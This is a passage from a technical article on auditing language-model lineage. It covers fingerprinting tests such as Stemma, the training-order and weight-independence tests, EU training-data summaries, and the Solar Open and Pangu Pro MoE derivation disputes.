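With 672 unrelated pairs, a false positive rate of 1% allows six false alarms, so the threshold depends on a handful of the highest unrelated scores. The threshold was also set on the same pairs used to test Stemma. An auditor has to set hers before she sees a new pair, and it may work less well on that pair. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) reports such a drop for a simpler test, which compared how many tokens different services counted in the same prompts. The test was perfect on the pairs used to develop it. With the thresholds frozen,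 it could assess only half of a fresh set of pairs, and among those it detected only half of the related ones.

*Stemma*'s results also don't show that it can detect distillation. Six of the seven groups included a distilled model, but *Stemma* grouped each one with the model whose weights it started from, not the model whose outputs it was trained on. For example, it counted a Mistral model trained on a DeepSeek model's outputs as a relative of Mistral. Recognising that relationship means detecting inherited weights, so a company that wants to know whether a rival trained on its model's answers needs a different experiment.

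A second test kept the weights fixed and changed how the seven instruction-tuned models were used, with new system prompts, roles to play (such as Stephen Hawking), instructions to reason step by step, retrieved documents or different sampling settings. Across 1,260 pairs, 168 of them related, Stemma reached an AUC of 0.995 and detected 93.5% of the related pairs at a 1% false positive rate.

These scores are higher than in the main test because the related pairs were closer. In 77 of the 168 related pairs, both systems ran identical weights under different settings, and the rest paired a base model with its own instruction-tuned version. The higher scores are encouraging for a buyer who suspects that two vendors are selling the same model with different instructions. But the changes were mild compared with what a commercial product may add, and they left the system able to answer exam questions.

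### Why the older methods did so badly

*Stemma* also ran four earlier methods on the 770 pairs: Nikolić and colleagues' next-word test, ZeroPrint, LLMPrint, and LLMmap, which uses a trained neural network to recognise models from their replies to eight fixed prompts. In the main comparison, each model received text in its usual format, which was plain text for base models and a chat template for most others. In a control experiment, every model received plain text.

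| Method | AUC, usual formats | Detected at 1% false positives | AUC, all plain text | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stemma | 0.967 | 87.8% | 0.965 | 89.8% |
| Next-word test | 0.556 | 19.4% | 0.988 | 81.6% |
| ZeroPrint | 0.617 | 19.4% | 0.807 | 13.3% |
| LLMmap | 0.665 | 10.2% | 0.652 | 4.1% |
| LLMPrint | 0.516 | 7.1% | 0.625 | 8.2% |

When every model received plain text, the next-word test's AUC rose from little better than chance to the highest in the table. So the models' next words contained plenty of evidence of lineage, but differences in format had hidden it. When the source was a base model, the test's AUC in the usual formats was 0.461, so unrelated pairs tended to score slightly higher than related ones. This is probably because nearly all of a base model's relatives used chat templates, while the other models that received plain text were mostly unrelated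 base models, and the shared format would have made them look similar to the source.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the older methods. *Stemma* scored the next-word test only by the share of matching words, without the comparison with controls that produces the test's verdict. That comparison might partly correct for the effect of a chat template if the template lowers a suspect's agreement with every candidate by a similar amount. LLMPrint ran with a third of its usual word pairs and a fifth of its usual optimisation rounds, because the full version would have taken over 240 days of processor time.

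An auditor who can send plain text to both models could reasonably use the next-word test, which is simpler and almost as sensitive at a 1% false positive rate. Commercial products seldom allow this, since the vendor decides what text surrounds the auditor's question. Multiple-choice questions work better there, because a change of format may alter the first word of a reply without altering the chosen answer.

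### Near the boundary or far from it

IPGuard puts its probes near a decision boundary because unrelated models are unlikely to give the same answers there. Stemma prioritizes questions on which the source's decision is far from switching, because fine-tuning moves boundaries and can easily reverse a close decision. The credit example shows how both choices can be right.

Suppose the source approves applicants with incomes of at least $50,000, and an unrelated system requires at least $58,000. A vendor fine-tunes a copy of the source, which moves the copy's switch point to $52,000. At $51,000 the source approves but the copy refuses, so a probe there would make them look unrelated. At $60,000 all three approve, so a probe there can't distinguish them. Only a probe between $52,000 and $58,000 groups the copy with the source and separates both from the unrelated system.

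IPGuard uses the margin k to place its probes in this middle band. On both CIFAR datasets, as Cao and colleagues increased k, IPGuard got better at separating derived classifiers from unrelated ones, then got worse once the probes were too far from the boundary. Stemma can use probes further from the boundary because it looks for confident mistakes that other models don't share. Where such mistakes exist, a probe can draw an answer that fine-tuning doesn't easily change and that unrelated models rarely give.

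Credit systems may make few mistakes of this kind, since no competent one will firmly refuse a rich applicant with no debts. For these systems, measuring the switch points directly, as Tang and colleagues did, makes more sense than guessing where the useful band lies. A $2,000 shift then appears as a small gap instead of a changed answer.

The best distance also depends on the test's purpose. *KBF* checks whether a service still runs the advertised model, using facts near the edge of what the model can reliably recall, including wrong answers that it gives repeatedly. Sensitivity to small changes can help with that check, but it would cause an auditor looking for distantly related systems to miss matches.

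### What the auditor needs from the source and the suspect

*Stemma* needs the source model's token probabilities to choose its probes, but only text replies from the suspect model. The purchasing manager doesn't have these probabilities for any vendor's model. She could estimate them by asking each question many times and counting the answers, but *Stemma*'s measured error rates wouldn't apply to that version. Bisection is more practical for her because it needs only decisions from both systems, but she would have to measure its error rate with her own controls.

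The suspect must also be able to answer multiple-choice questions. A product that returns only "approve" or "refuse" has two possible decisions instead of four, so random guesses would match half the time instead of a quarter, and the auditor would need more probes to tell related systems from unrelated ones. A product that refuses all exam questions would get an alignment score of zero even if it ran the source model unchanged. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* recommends keeping such uninformative measurements separate from evidence that two systems differ. For Stemma, that would mean reporting the share of unreadable replies next to the score.

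The published error rates also assume that the vendor hasn't adapted to the test. Since MMLU is public, a vendor could train its model to answer those questions differently, or detect them and pass them to another model. *Stemma* suggests drawing probes from several collections or writing private questions, but it didn't test whether either would defeat a determined vendor. The credit test has a similar weakness, because a vendor might notice thousands of applications that are identical except for income. The auditor can make them less conspicuous by mixing the profiles and spreading the queries over time, though not for so long that the vendor updates the system during the test.

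In its ethics statement, *Stemma* advises against accusing anyone based on a score alone, because a false match could cause legal or reputational harm. It recommends weighing the score together with the model's documentation, licences and development records.

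## Training-data records and the training-order test

Development records can show that two models learned from the same data. This is weaker evidence of a common origin when many unrelated models also used that data. Heffernan's *AI Is Taking What You Publish and What You Type* cites a Mozilla Foundation count in which at least 64% of 47 large language models published between 2019 and October 2023 had learned from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

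Suppose an auditor puts the chance that model B derives from model A at 1%, then learns that both used Common Crawl. If B derives from A, the overlap is certain. If it doesn't, the chance of overlap is still 64%. The discovery therefore multiplies the odds by 1/0.64, or about 1.6, and raises the probability to only about 1.6%. If the shared dataset were a private one that only one in a hundred unrelated models used, the odds would rise a hundredfold and the probability to about 50%. Even then, the developers of A and B may have bought the data from the same supplier, so the auditor should find out who else had access to it.

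Developers usually remove duplicates and junk from a web archive before training on it, and each company's filters keep different pages. If two training sets contain the same pages, cut at the same points and with the same processing errors, they probably came from the same filtered file. This is stronger evidence of a common origin than shared use of the raw archive, unless the filtered file is public and widely used. Shared synthetic data, which is text that an AI model wrote for training, can establish a common origin directly, because two models trained on the same model's outputs both derive partly from that model.

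Cut-off dates, the latest dates on which developers collected data, are mostly useful for ruling relationships out, because a model can't have learned from outputs produced after its cut-off. Similar cut-offs are weak evidence of a common origin, since models released around the same time often have them anyway. Different cut-offs don't show that two models are unrelated, because developers can fine-tune older weights on newer data.

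### What the EU's public summary contains

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of a general-purpose model's training content when they put the model on the EU market. The deadline for older models is August 2027. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what developers must disclose.

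| Evidence an auditor might want | What the summary must contain |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of those that exceed 3% of the public data of their type, such as text or images |
| Filtered versions | No separate listing |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and of what type |
| Other private datasets | Names only if already publicly known |
| Websites the developer collected itself | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content (less for small companies) |
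| Synthetic data | Names of the general-purpose models that wrote it, if they are on the market |
| Base model | Its name, if it was already on the EU market |
| Cut-off date | Month and year |
| Amount of text | One of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |

To protect trade secrets, the template omits much of the evidence that would best distinguish related models from unrelated ones. Two developers who licensed the same rare archive would each report only that they had licensed data. A developer who uses a public dataset generated by another model reports it as a public dataset and need not name that model. Two companies that fine-tuned the same unreleased model would have nothing to enter as a base model.

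The duty also falls on the model's provider. A vendor that only adds instructions and business rules to someone else's model probably has no summary of its own to publish, so the purchasing manager may not find one for any of her three products.

If developers name the base model, the summary can identify an ancestor immediately. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, assessed the five summaries they could find in January 2026. One described Bielik, a Polish model, as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model. Another, for Hugging Face's SmolLM3, gave no details of the earlier model its developers had modified. The researchers found no summaries from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

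Some of these companies have since published their summaries. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", and OpenAI states the same for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2. In Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the entry for model dependencies is "Not applicable". These are the companies' own statements, and they concern only inherited weights. Any distillation belongs in the synthetic-data field.

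Comparing the summaries is laborious because there is no central registry, as Maynard notes in *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*. In the eleven summaries Maynard compared, six models fell in the top size band, including Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion parameters. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra among the models for which the lab could not find a required summary.

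California has had a similar law since January 2026. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls early disclosures under such laws vague, and argues that even a fuller list of contents would not explain how or why developers chose their data. Knowing about those choices would also help an auditor tell unrelated training sets apart.

### How the order of training leaves a trace

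The training-order test needs a much more detailed record, the order in which a model saw its training documents. Kuditipudi and colleagues published the test in October 2025. It works because language models tend to remember recent training text better than earlier text, which later training partly overwrites. The training order therefore leaves a trace in the model's weights, and a derived model inherits it. A model trained separately on the same documents in a different random order does not have this trace.

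The test can therefore distinguish shared data from shared weights, which tests of behaviour sometimes can't do. EleutherAI trained two versions of its open model Pythia separately on nearly identical data. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the two versions chose the same next word on 79.8% of prompts, while one fine-tuned model agreed with its parent on only 77.1%. The next-word test of Nikolić and colleagues would have classified the two separately trained versions as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. This was a hard case for the test, because the prompts came from the models' shared training data and the controls were not close matches for either model.

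The statistic is

φ = ρ(log μ(xᵢ), tᵢ)

where xᵢ is a passage from the training data, tᵢ is its position in the training order, and μ(xᵢ) is the probability that the suspect model assigns to the passage. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. If the suspect inherited the trace, later passages should tend to be slightly more probable.

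Some passages are easy for any model to predict, whenever it saw them. To remove this effect, Kuditipudi and colleagues also used a reference model μ₀ that they knew to be independent of the training order:

φ = ρ(log [μ(xᵢ)/μ₀(xᵢ)], tᵢ)

### Five documents and 120 orderings

A developer shuffles five documents, trains a model on them in sequence and records the order. Later, it suspects that a rival's model derives from its own. It scores each document by its average log-probability per token under both the suspect model and a reference model. Scores closer to zero mean that the text was more predictable to the model.

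| Document | Position in training | Suspect's score | Reference's score | Difference | Rank of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −3.10 | −3.12 | 0.02 | 1 |
| B | 2 | −2.40 | −2.45 | 0.05 | 2 |
| C | 3 | −3.60 | −3.69 | 0.09 | 4 |
| D | 4 | −2.90 | −2.97 | 0.07 | 3 |
| E | 5 | −3.30 | −3.42 | 0.12 | 5 |

The suspect's scores alone reveal nothing, since their rank correlation with the training order is −0.3. The differences follow the order almost perfectly. Only C and D are out of place, each by one position, so the squared differences in rank add up to 2:

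ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / [5 × (5² − 1)] = 0.9

Five documents can appear in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. One of these matches the suspect's ranking exactly, and four more differ from it by one swap of adjacent documents. All other orders give a correlation below 0.9. The p-value is therefore 5/120, or about 0.04.

The random shuffle makes this p-value exact. If the suspect has no connection with the training run, its ranking of the documents would have been the same whichever order the developer had drawn. All 120 orders were equally likely, so the chance of drawing one that matched the ranking at least this well was 5 in 120. The calculation doesn't depend on what the documents contain, how the rival trained its model or how similar unrelated models usually are. The previous tests needed control models to measure that similarity, and the number of controls limited how low the p-value could go.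 This test uses the other possible orders for comparison instead, and their number grows very quickly with the number of documents.

With thousands of documents, nobody can list every order. Kuditipudi and colleagues instead convert the correlation into a p-value with a standard formula:

t = ρ × √[(n − 2)/(1 − ρ²)]

The formula closely approximates the full count, although for p-values as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰ only the rough size is meaningful. The test needs so much text because the correlations in the experiments were small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. For a correlation of 0.01, the formula gives t = 3.2 and a p-value of about 0.0008 with 100,000 passages, and t = 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³ with a million.

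### When the auditor can query the suspect

Kuditipudi and colleagues ran the test on 41 models derived from Pythia or OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers of both families have released their training data and its order. The derived models had 1 to 12 billion parameters, and their makers had fine-tuned them, trained them on people's preferences or averaged several versions.

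| Ancestor | Models tested | Tokens scored per model | p-value below 10⁻⁸ | Highest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 29 | 6.4 million | 25 | 0.64 |
| OLMo and OLMo 2 | 8 | 64 million | 7 | 0.0000002 |
| OLMo 1.7 | 4 | 320 million | 2 | 0.00002 |

These token counts assume 64-token passages, as in the paper's detailed description. The paper's main text reports some passage counts as token counts, which would make the test appear to need only 1/64 as many tokens.

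The test clearly missed three of the 41 models, all descendants of Pythia with about 1.4 billion parameters. These three had become much worse than their ancestor at predicting the text it was trained on, and Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that a model escapes detection only if its quality falls seriously. But a vendor with a narrow product, such as one that answers only financial questions, might accept that loss, and its customers might not notice it.

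The test's main strength is its low false positive rate. In more than a hundred comparisons between a model and a training order not used to train it, the lowest p-value was 0.014, about what chance would produce.

The order of OLMo's first pass through its data was still detectable after the model had trained on another 544 billion tokens, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. For OLMo 1.7, after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, the p-value was below 0.0001, but the test required 256 million tokens of queries.

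The test also found an apparent error in a widely used model's documentation. EleutherAI lists pythia-2.8b-deduped as trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates. The test found no evidence that the model had seen the data in that version's order (p = 0.91), but strong evidence for the original version's order (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). An auditor who compared only the written records would have attributed the wrong training data to the model.

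Many commercial services return text without probabilities. For these, the auditor can send the first 16 tokens of a training passage and check whether the suspect replies with the passage's next token. On OLMo, one reply to each of three million such prompts gave a p-value of 0.00016, and four replies to each lowered it to 0.0000006. This works only if the product continues the text instead of answering it.

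### When only the suspect's text is available

Sometimes the auditor can't choose the prompts. She may have only a vendor's published reports or the posts of a social media account. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two methods for this situation.

The first counts matching phrases of up to eight tokens between the suspect's text and each batch of training documents, then correlates the counts with the order of the batches. A model should repeat phrases from later batches slightly more often. The experiment used a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and the order of its first 100,000 training steps. The table gives the median p-value over ten trials.

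| Further training after those steps | 1.28 million tokens of text | 6.4 million | 19.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 43,000 steps | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

With 640,000 tokens, the median was 0.30 even for the unchanged model. A single vendor's reports would rarely be long enough. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest the method might instead help a developer estimate how much of the text on a platform comes from its model.

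The second method needs far less text but far more computing. The developer goes back to a copy of its model saved shortly before the end of training, reshuffles the remaining documents and repeats the last stage several times. If the suspect model's text came from the original model, the original should assign it a higher probability than the retrained copies do. The score is the original's log-probability minus the copies' average, divided by the copies' standard deviation.

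For a tiny model with three million parameters, trained on children's stories, 320 tokens of text were enough for a p-value below 0.001, and the developer had to repeat only the last 2% of training. But once someone had fine-tuned the model on as little as 1% of its original amount of training data, the method stopped working, even when it used 32,000 tokens of text.

The evidence from larger models is much weaker. The Allen Institute had trained three versions of OLMo 2 on different shuffles of the same final 50 billion tokens, so Kuditipudi and colleagues treated one version as the original and the other two as copies. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was 0.006 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.0014 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

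These p-values are approximate because they assume that the scores follow a bell curve and that the copies' standard deviation is accurate. Two copies give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation, and allowing for that raises the p-value of 0.0014 to about 0.12. Without the bell-curve assumption, two copies can't give a p-value below 1/3. The text also came from the unmodified original model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work on a fine-tuned commercial model.

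### Who can run the test

The test requires knowing the training order. For most commercial models, only the developer knows it, so a purchasing manager can't use the test.

The training order must also have been random. If a developer saved its best-written documents for last, any competent model might predict the later documents better, and the test would wrongly link unrelated models to that developer. The test can still work if training happened in stages, as long as the developer shuffled the documents within a stage and the test uses only the order within that stage.

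A low p-value connects the suspect with a training order, which several models can share. EleutherAI trained the different sizes of Pythia separately but on data in the same order. The 1.4-billion-parameter and 12-billion-parameter models both match that order, with p-values of 10⁻²³ and 10⁻¹⁸⁴, although neither descends from the other. A developer who reuses one order for several models can therefore show that a suspect is connected with that group, but not which member it came from.

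The cost depends on how the suspect's vendor charges. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a test with eight million short passages would cost $179 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. The test would take 56 million queries, so at one cent per query, which a forecasting product could easily charge, it would cost $560,000. The second text-only method could cost far more for a large model, because the developer has to repeat part of its training several times.

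Developers may not want to publish their training data, for fear of copyright claims or of helping competitors. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose that developers give an independent third party only part of the training order, such as the relative positions of the Wikipedia articles. Part of a random order is itself random, so the p-value remains valid, but testing fewer passages makes a real connection harder to detect.

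The third party would also need to know that the order is genuine. A developer could frame a rival by scoring documents on the rival's model, sorting them by score and presenting that list as its own training order. The test would then return a tiny p-value even if the two models were unrelated. To prevent this, the developer could deposit a signed copy of the order with someone else before the rival's model exists.

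## Comparing weights: the Solar Open and Pangu disputes

The training-order test needs a record that usually only the developer has. An auditor doesn't need that record if both models' weights are public, because she can compare the weights directly. Accusers did this in two public disputes, over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE in July 2025 and the South Korean model Solar Open 100B in January 2026. Each accusation relied on a high similarity score, which is evidence of a common origin only if unrelated models score lower. One weight-based test provides a baseline for unrelated models without using outside models, because it generates its own controls.

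### Shuffled copies as controls

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which combine the layer's inputs in different ways. The order of the units is arbitrary, because swapping any two of them, along with all their connections, doesn't change the model's outputs. Training starts from random weights, and standard training methods treat every unit alike, so every order is equally likely to emerge.

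*Independence Tests for Language Models*, which Kuditipudi also co-wrote, builds a test on this symmetry. The auditor shuffles the hidden units of model A to make, say, 99 copies, and measures how similar each copy's weights are to those of model B. If A and B are unrelated, the original A should resemble B no more than the copies do. If B is a fine-tuned version of A, each unit of B still resembles the unit in the same position in A, and shuffling destroys that resemblance. If the original A is more similar to B than all 99 copies are, the p-value is 0.01. Because the copies serve as the controls, the auditor can make as many as she likes and doesn't need to know the history of any third model. The guarantee depends only on how A's developer trained A, so that developer can test a rival's model without trusting anything the rival says about it.

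Reaching a p-value of one in a billion this way would take about a billion copies, so the paper also gives a faster test. A program pairs each hidden unit in A with one in B to maximize the pairs' total similarity. It then calculates the rank correlation between the units' positions in A and their partners' positions in B. For unrelated models the pairing is effectively random, and the correlation has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1) for n units. With 10,001 units that is 0.01, so a correlation of 0.1 would be ten standard deviations from zero.

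The test does this for every layer and combines the p-values by Fisher's method, which compares −2 times the sum of their logarithms with a known distribution. Weak evidence from many layers can add up to strong evidence, so if 32 layers each gave a p-value of 0.2, the combined p-value would be about 0.0015.

### Results on 21 models

The main experiment used 21 public models with the same architecture as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Developers had trained six of them from scratch, and the other 15 descended from those six. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test gave extremely small p-values for all 69. One descendant of Llama 2, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

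Comparing outputs would have misled the auditor here. *Independence Tests for Language Models* also measured how far the models' next-word probabilities differed. By that measure, two unrelated models were closer to Llama 2 than its descendant Code Llama was. Comparing the same models' weights with Llama 2's gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for Code Llama and p-values between 0.16 and 0.88 for the unrelated models.

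Shared training data didn't cause false alarms either. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same dataset, with different random starting weights and different data orders. At four points during training, comparing their weights gave p-values from 0.64 to 0.82.

The test also linked the weights of Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to those of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. This supported an existing suspicion that the two models were related.

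Even with the weights, though, a low p-value doesn't show which model came first, and a high one doesn't exclude distillation.

### A version for disguised copies

The exact p-values also assume that nobody has tampered with the order of the units. A vendor who copies A can shuffle its units without changing how the product works, and the test will then fail to detect the copying.

A second test in the same paper aims to withstand this. In most current language models, each hidden unit in certain blocks computes two quantities from the same inputs, using two separate sets of weights, and multiplies them. A vendor who reorders the units must reorder both sets of weights in the same way, or the model's behaviour changes. The test pairs the units of A and B twice, once by each quantity, and checks whether the two pairings agree. They agree if one model is a shuffled copy of the other, whatever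 order the vendor chose, and only by chance if the models are unrelated.

This version has no mathematical guarantee, since nobody can list every change to the weights that leaves a model's behaviour intact. In practice, its scores behaved like p-values, spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 unrelated pairs and practically zero for all the related ones. The researchers then tried to defeat it by replacing a block in Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, with one that started with random weights and had twice as many units, and training the new block to imitate the old one. They did this for each of the model's 32 blocks in turn, and the test still linked every retrained block to Llama 2.

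The test can also compare models of different sizes, and individual parts of models. Meta made its 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 by removing parts of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the test identified which blocks Meta had probably kept. For GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, which Nikolić and colleagues treated as independent base models, the score was about 10⁻⁶³. The paper classes the two as related, which under its definition means that DistilGPT2 inherited weights from GPT-2 as well as learning from its outputs.

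### The accusation against Solar Open

Solar Open 100B is a 100-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company Upstage. Digital Today reports that on 1 January 2026 Seok-hyun Ko, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed on the code-sharing site GitHub that Solar derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The South Korean government had selected Solar for a project to build an independent national foundation model, and one of the project's five teams was due to be dropped after an evaluation that month.

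His evidence included the models' normalisation parameters. In each layer, these are lists of 4,096 multipliers that keep the values passing through the model in a workable range. *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, Sionic AI's later review of its own claim, gives the original cosine similarity as 0.99.

Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers, a and b, point in the same direction:

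cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. The result is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles. Lists of positive numbers can't be at right angles, so they always score above 0, and a score of 0.99 can make them look more alike than they are.

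Take two lists of four multipliers:

a = (0.8, 1.2, 0.8, 1.2)

b = (0.8, 0.8, 1.2, 1.2)

Their patterns are unrelated. Where a is high, b is high half the time and low half the time. Yet

a · b = 0.64 + 0.96 + 0.96 + 1.44 = 4.00

|a| × |b| = √4.16 × √4.16 = 4.16

**cosine similarity = 4.00 / 4.16 ≈ 0.96**

Now subtract each list's mean, which is 1:

a′ = (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2)

b′ = (−0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2)

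a′ · b′ = 0.04 − 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.04 = 0

**cosine similarity after subtracting the means = 0**

The second figure is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. The 0.96 came entirely from all the numbers being close to 1. Even if b were the exact opposite of a, high wherever a is low, the cosine similarity would still be 0.92, while the correlation would be −1.

For two long unrelated lists, each with mean m and standard deviation s, the cosine similarity is about m² / (m² + s²). It reaches 0.99 when the standard deviation is a tenth of the mean. Shuffling one list leaves this expected value unchanged, so the shuffled-copy test would have exposed the problem.

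Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of the numbers. Solar's multipliers averaged roughly 0.3 to 0.4 and GLM's about 1.0, but this difference has no effect on the score.

### The control comparisons

In its review, Sionic AI recalculated the similarities and added two models. INTELLECT-3 is a known fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air. Phi-3.5-MoE is a Microsoft model that Sionic AI treats as unrelated to the others.

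| Pair | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The 0.95 is an average over layers, and Solar and GLM reached 0.99 in their most similar layer. By the measure behind the original accusation, Phi was about as similar to Solar and to GLM as those two were to each other, but by correlation, only models already known to be related matched.

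The review also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. If Solar had started from GLM's weights, its tenth layer should resemble GLM's tenth layer more than GLM's thirtieth. The average cosine similarity was 0.950 for pairs of layers with the same number and 0.940 for all other pairs, and the correlations were 0.013 and 0.011. This comparison requires no third model and could have been part of the original analysis.

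If INTELLECT-3's developers had left the normalisation parameters unchanged during fine-tuning, a perfect match would be automatic and the model would be a poor control. Sionic AI checked and found that more than 90% of the values had changed in the first three layers, but fewer than 10% in most later layers, and that the changes were tiny. INTELLECT-3 therefore shows what a lightly altered descendant looks like, but not how much similarity would remain after a developer had retrained a copy for trillions of tokens.

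For that reason, the correlation of 0.01 removes Ko's evidence but doesn't prove that Solar is independent. A copier could also have reset these parameters and kept the rest of the weights. Sionic AI revised its earlier conclusion but held that normalisation parameters alone can't establish whether one model derives from another. It recommended comparing the weights of Solar, GLM and other open models with more robust methods.

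### What Upstage showed

Upstage responded within a day. On 2 January its chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, held a briefing for about 70 people from industry and government, and some 2,000 more watched online. According to Digital Today, he presented training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and demanded an apology.

Checkpoints were the most useful evidence he could have offered. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and predicts text badly at first, while one that starts from GLM's weights predicts it well from the beginning. Outsiders with an early checkpoint could measure how well it predicts text and compare its weights with GLM's. Logs are easier to invent than checkpoints. Both are more convincing if independent experts examine the files themselves, which a presentation doesn't allow.

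Kim also compared the tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. GLM's has about 150,000 entries, Solar's has 196,000, and they share about 80,000. That is 41% of Solar's vocabulary, and Kim said that tokenizers from the same family usually share more than 70%. If Upstage had kept GLM's whole vocabulary and added to it, the overlap would have been 150,000 / 196,000, or 77%. The figures rule out that kind of copying, but a developer can replace a tokenizer and keep most of the model's weights.

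One of Kim's arguments was weak. He said the disputed parameters made up only about 0.0004% of the model, and that this showed the other 99.9996% to be completely different. The small share is a good reason not to base an accusation on those parameters, but it isn't evidence about the remaining weights, which Ko's comparison hadn't covered.

Ko had also pointed to similarities in the code and to its licence notices. Kim replied that Upstage had used parts of an open-source codebase from Hugging Face to make the model easier to run, as the licence allowed, and had since corrected the attribution. Shared code of this kind is weak evidence of shared weights, because developers can run unrelated weights with the same program.

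### The accusation against Pangu Pro MoE

The Pangu accusers used a better measure and included more comparisons. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain many parallel sub-networks, only some of which run for each token. Huawei released the model's weights and said it had trained the model on 13 trillion tokens. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), writing as the Honest AGI Community, claimed in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had instead built it by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Upcycling means copying an ordinary model's weights into a mixture-of-experts model and continuing training.

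Their method uses the attention weights, which control how a model relates each token to earlier ones. Every layer has four tables of them, called Q, K, V and O. For each table, the method takes four steps:

1. Calculate the standard deviation of all the weights in the table, layer by layer. This gives one sequence of numbers per model, running from the first layer to the last.
2. Rescale each sequence to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
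3. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its sequence to the length of the other by interpolation.
4. Correlate the two models' sequences.

For Pangu and Qwen-2.5 14B, the correlations were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also tested models known to be related, and found that the sequences stayed almost identical when NVIDIA fine-tuned a Llama model and strongly similar when Alibaba upcycled one of its own small models. The Alibaba case is the most relevant control because they accused Huawei of making the same kind of change.

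Huawei denied that it had built Pangu Pro MoE by further training another company's model.

### What the 0.927 is worth

The mistake in the Solar analysis doesn't apply here, because a correlation already subtracts the mean. But it doesn't remove a shared trend, which can make unrelated systems correlate strongly, as it did with the credit systems' switch points. The spread of attention weights may change similarly with depth in most language models. The accusers' own results suggest that it does, since they found correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for unrelated models, which should otherwise centre on zero.

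Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, so a model with 48 layers provides fewer than 48 independent observations. The usual p-value for a correlation is calculated as if the layers were independent, so it is too low. Yoon and colleagues call the chance of a coincidence "extremely low", but they don't estimate how often unrelated models of similar design would score above 0.9. Within the Qwen family, they report correlations of up to 0.9 and attribute the variation to models that share training infrastructure and methods. If shared methods alone can produce 0.9, then 0.927 is less unusual than a comparison with the 0.3 to 0.7 range suggests.

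Later researchers tested the standard-deviation method on more models, with mixed results. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, ran it on LeafBench, the collection also used to test ZeroPrint. It detected 99.2% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. This is good evidence that the method recognises ordinary descendants, and it makes the accusation harder to dismiss than it was in July 2025.

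Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, found that the method gave high scores to models with a common base, as did the older methods they tested. But its scores for unrelated models overlapped noticeably with those for models of different sizes from the same series, which share a design and training process but not necessarily any weights. A high score can therefore reflect a similar way of building models rather than shared weights. This matters for Pangu because an upcycled model that has since trained on trillions of tokens may score lower than a lightly fine-tuned one, which would put it closer to the range where the method is unreliable.

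Chen and colleagues propose a replacement that separated the groups better. It takes the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each table and correlates the results across layers. When the weights average about zero, this value is almost proportional to their standard deviation, so the two methods should give nearly the same results for attention tables. The improvement probably comes from including other parts of each layer. Yoon and colleagues examined those parts separately and reported a close match between Pangu and Qwen there too, which strengthens their case somewhat.

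### A test that could settle the Pangu question

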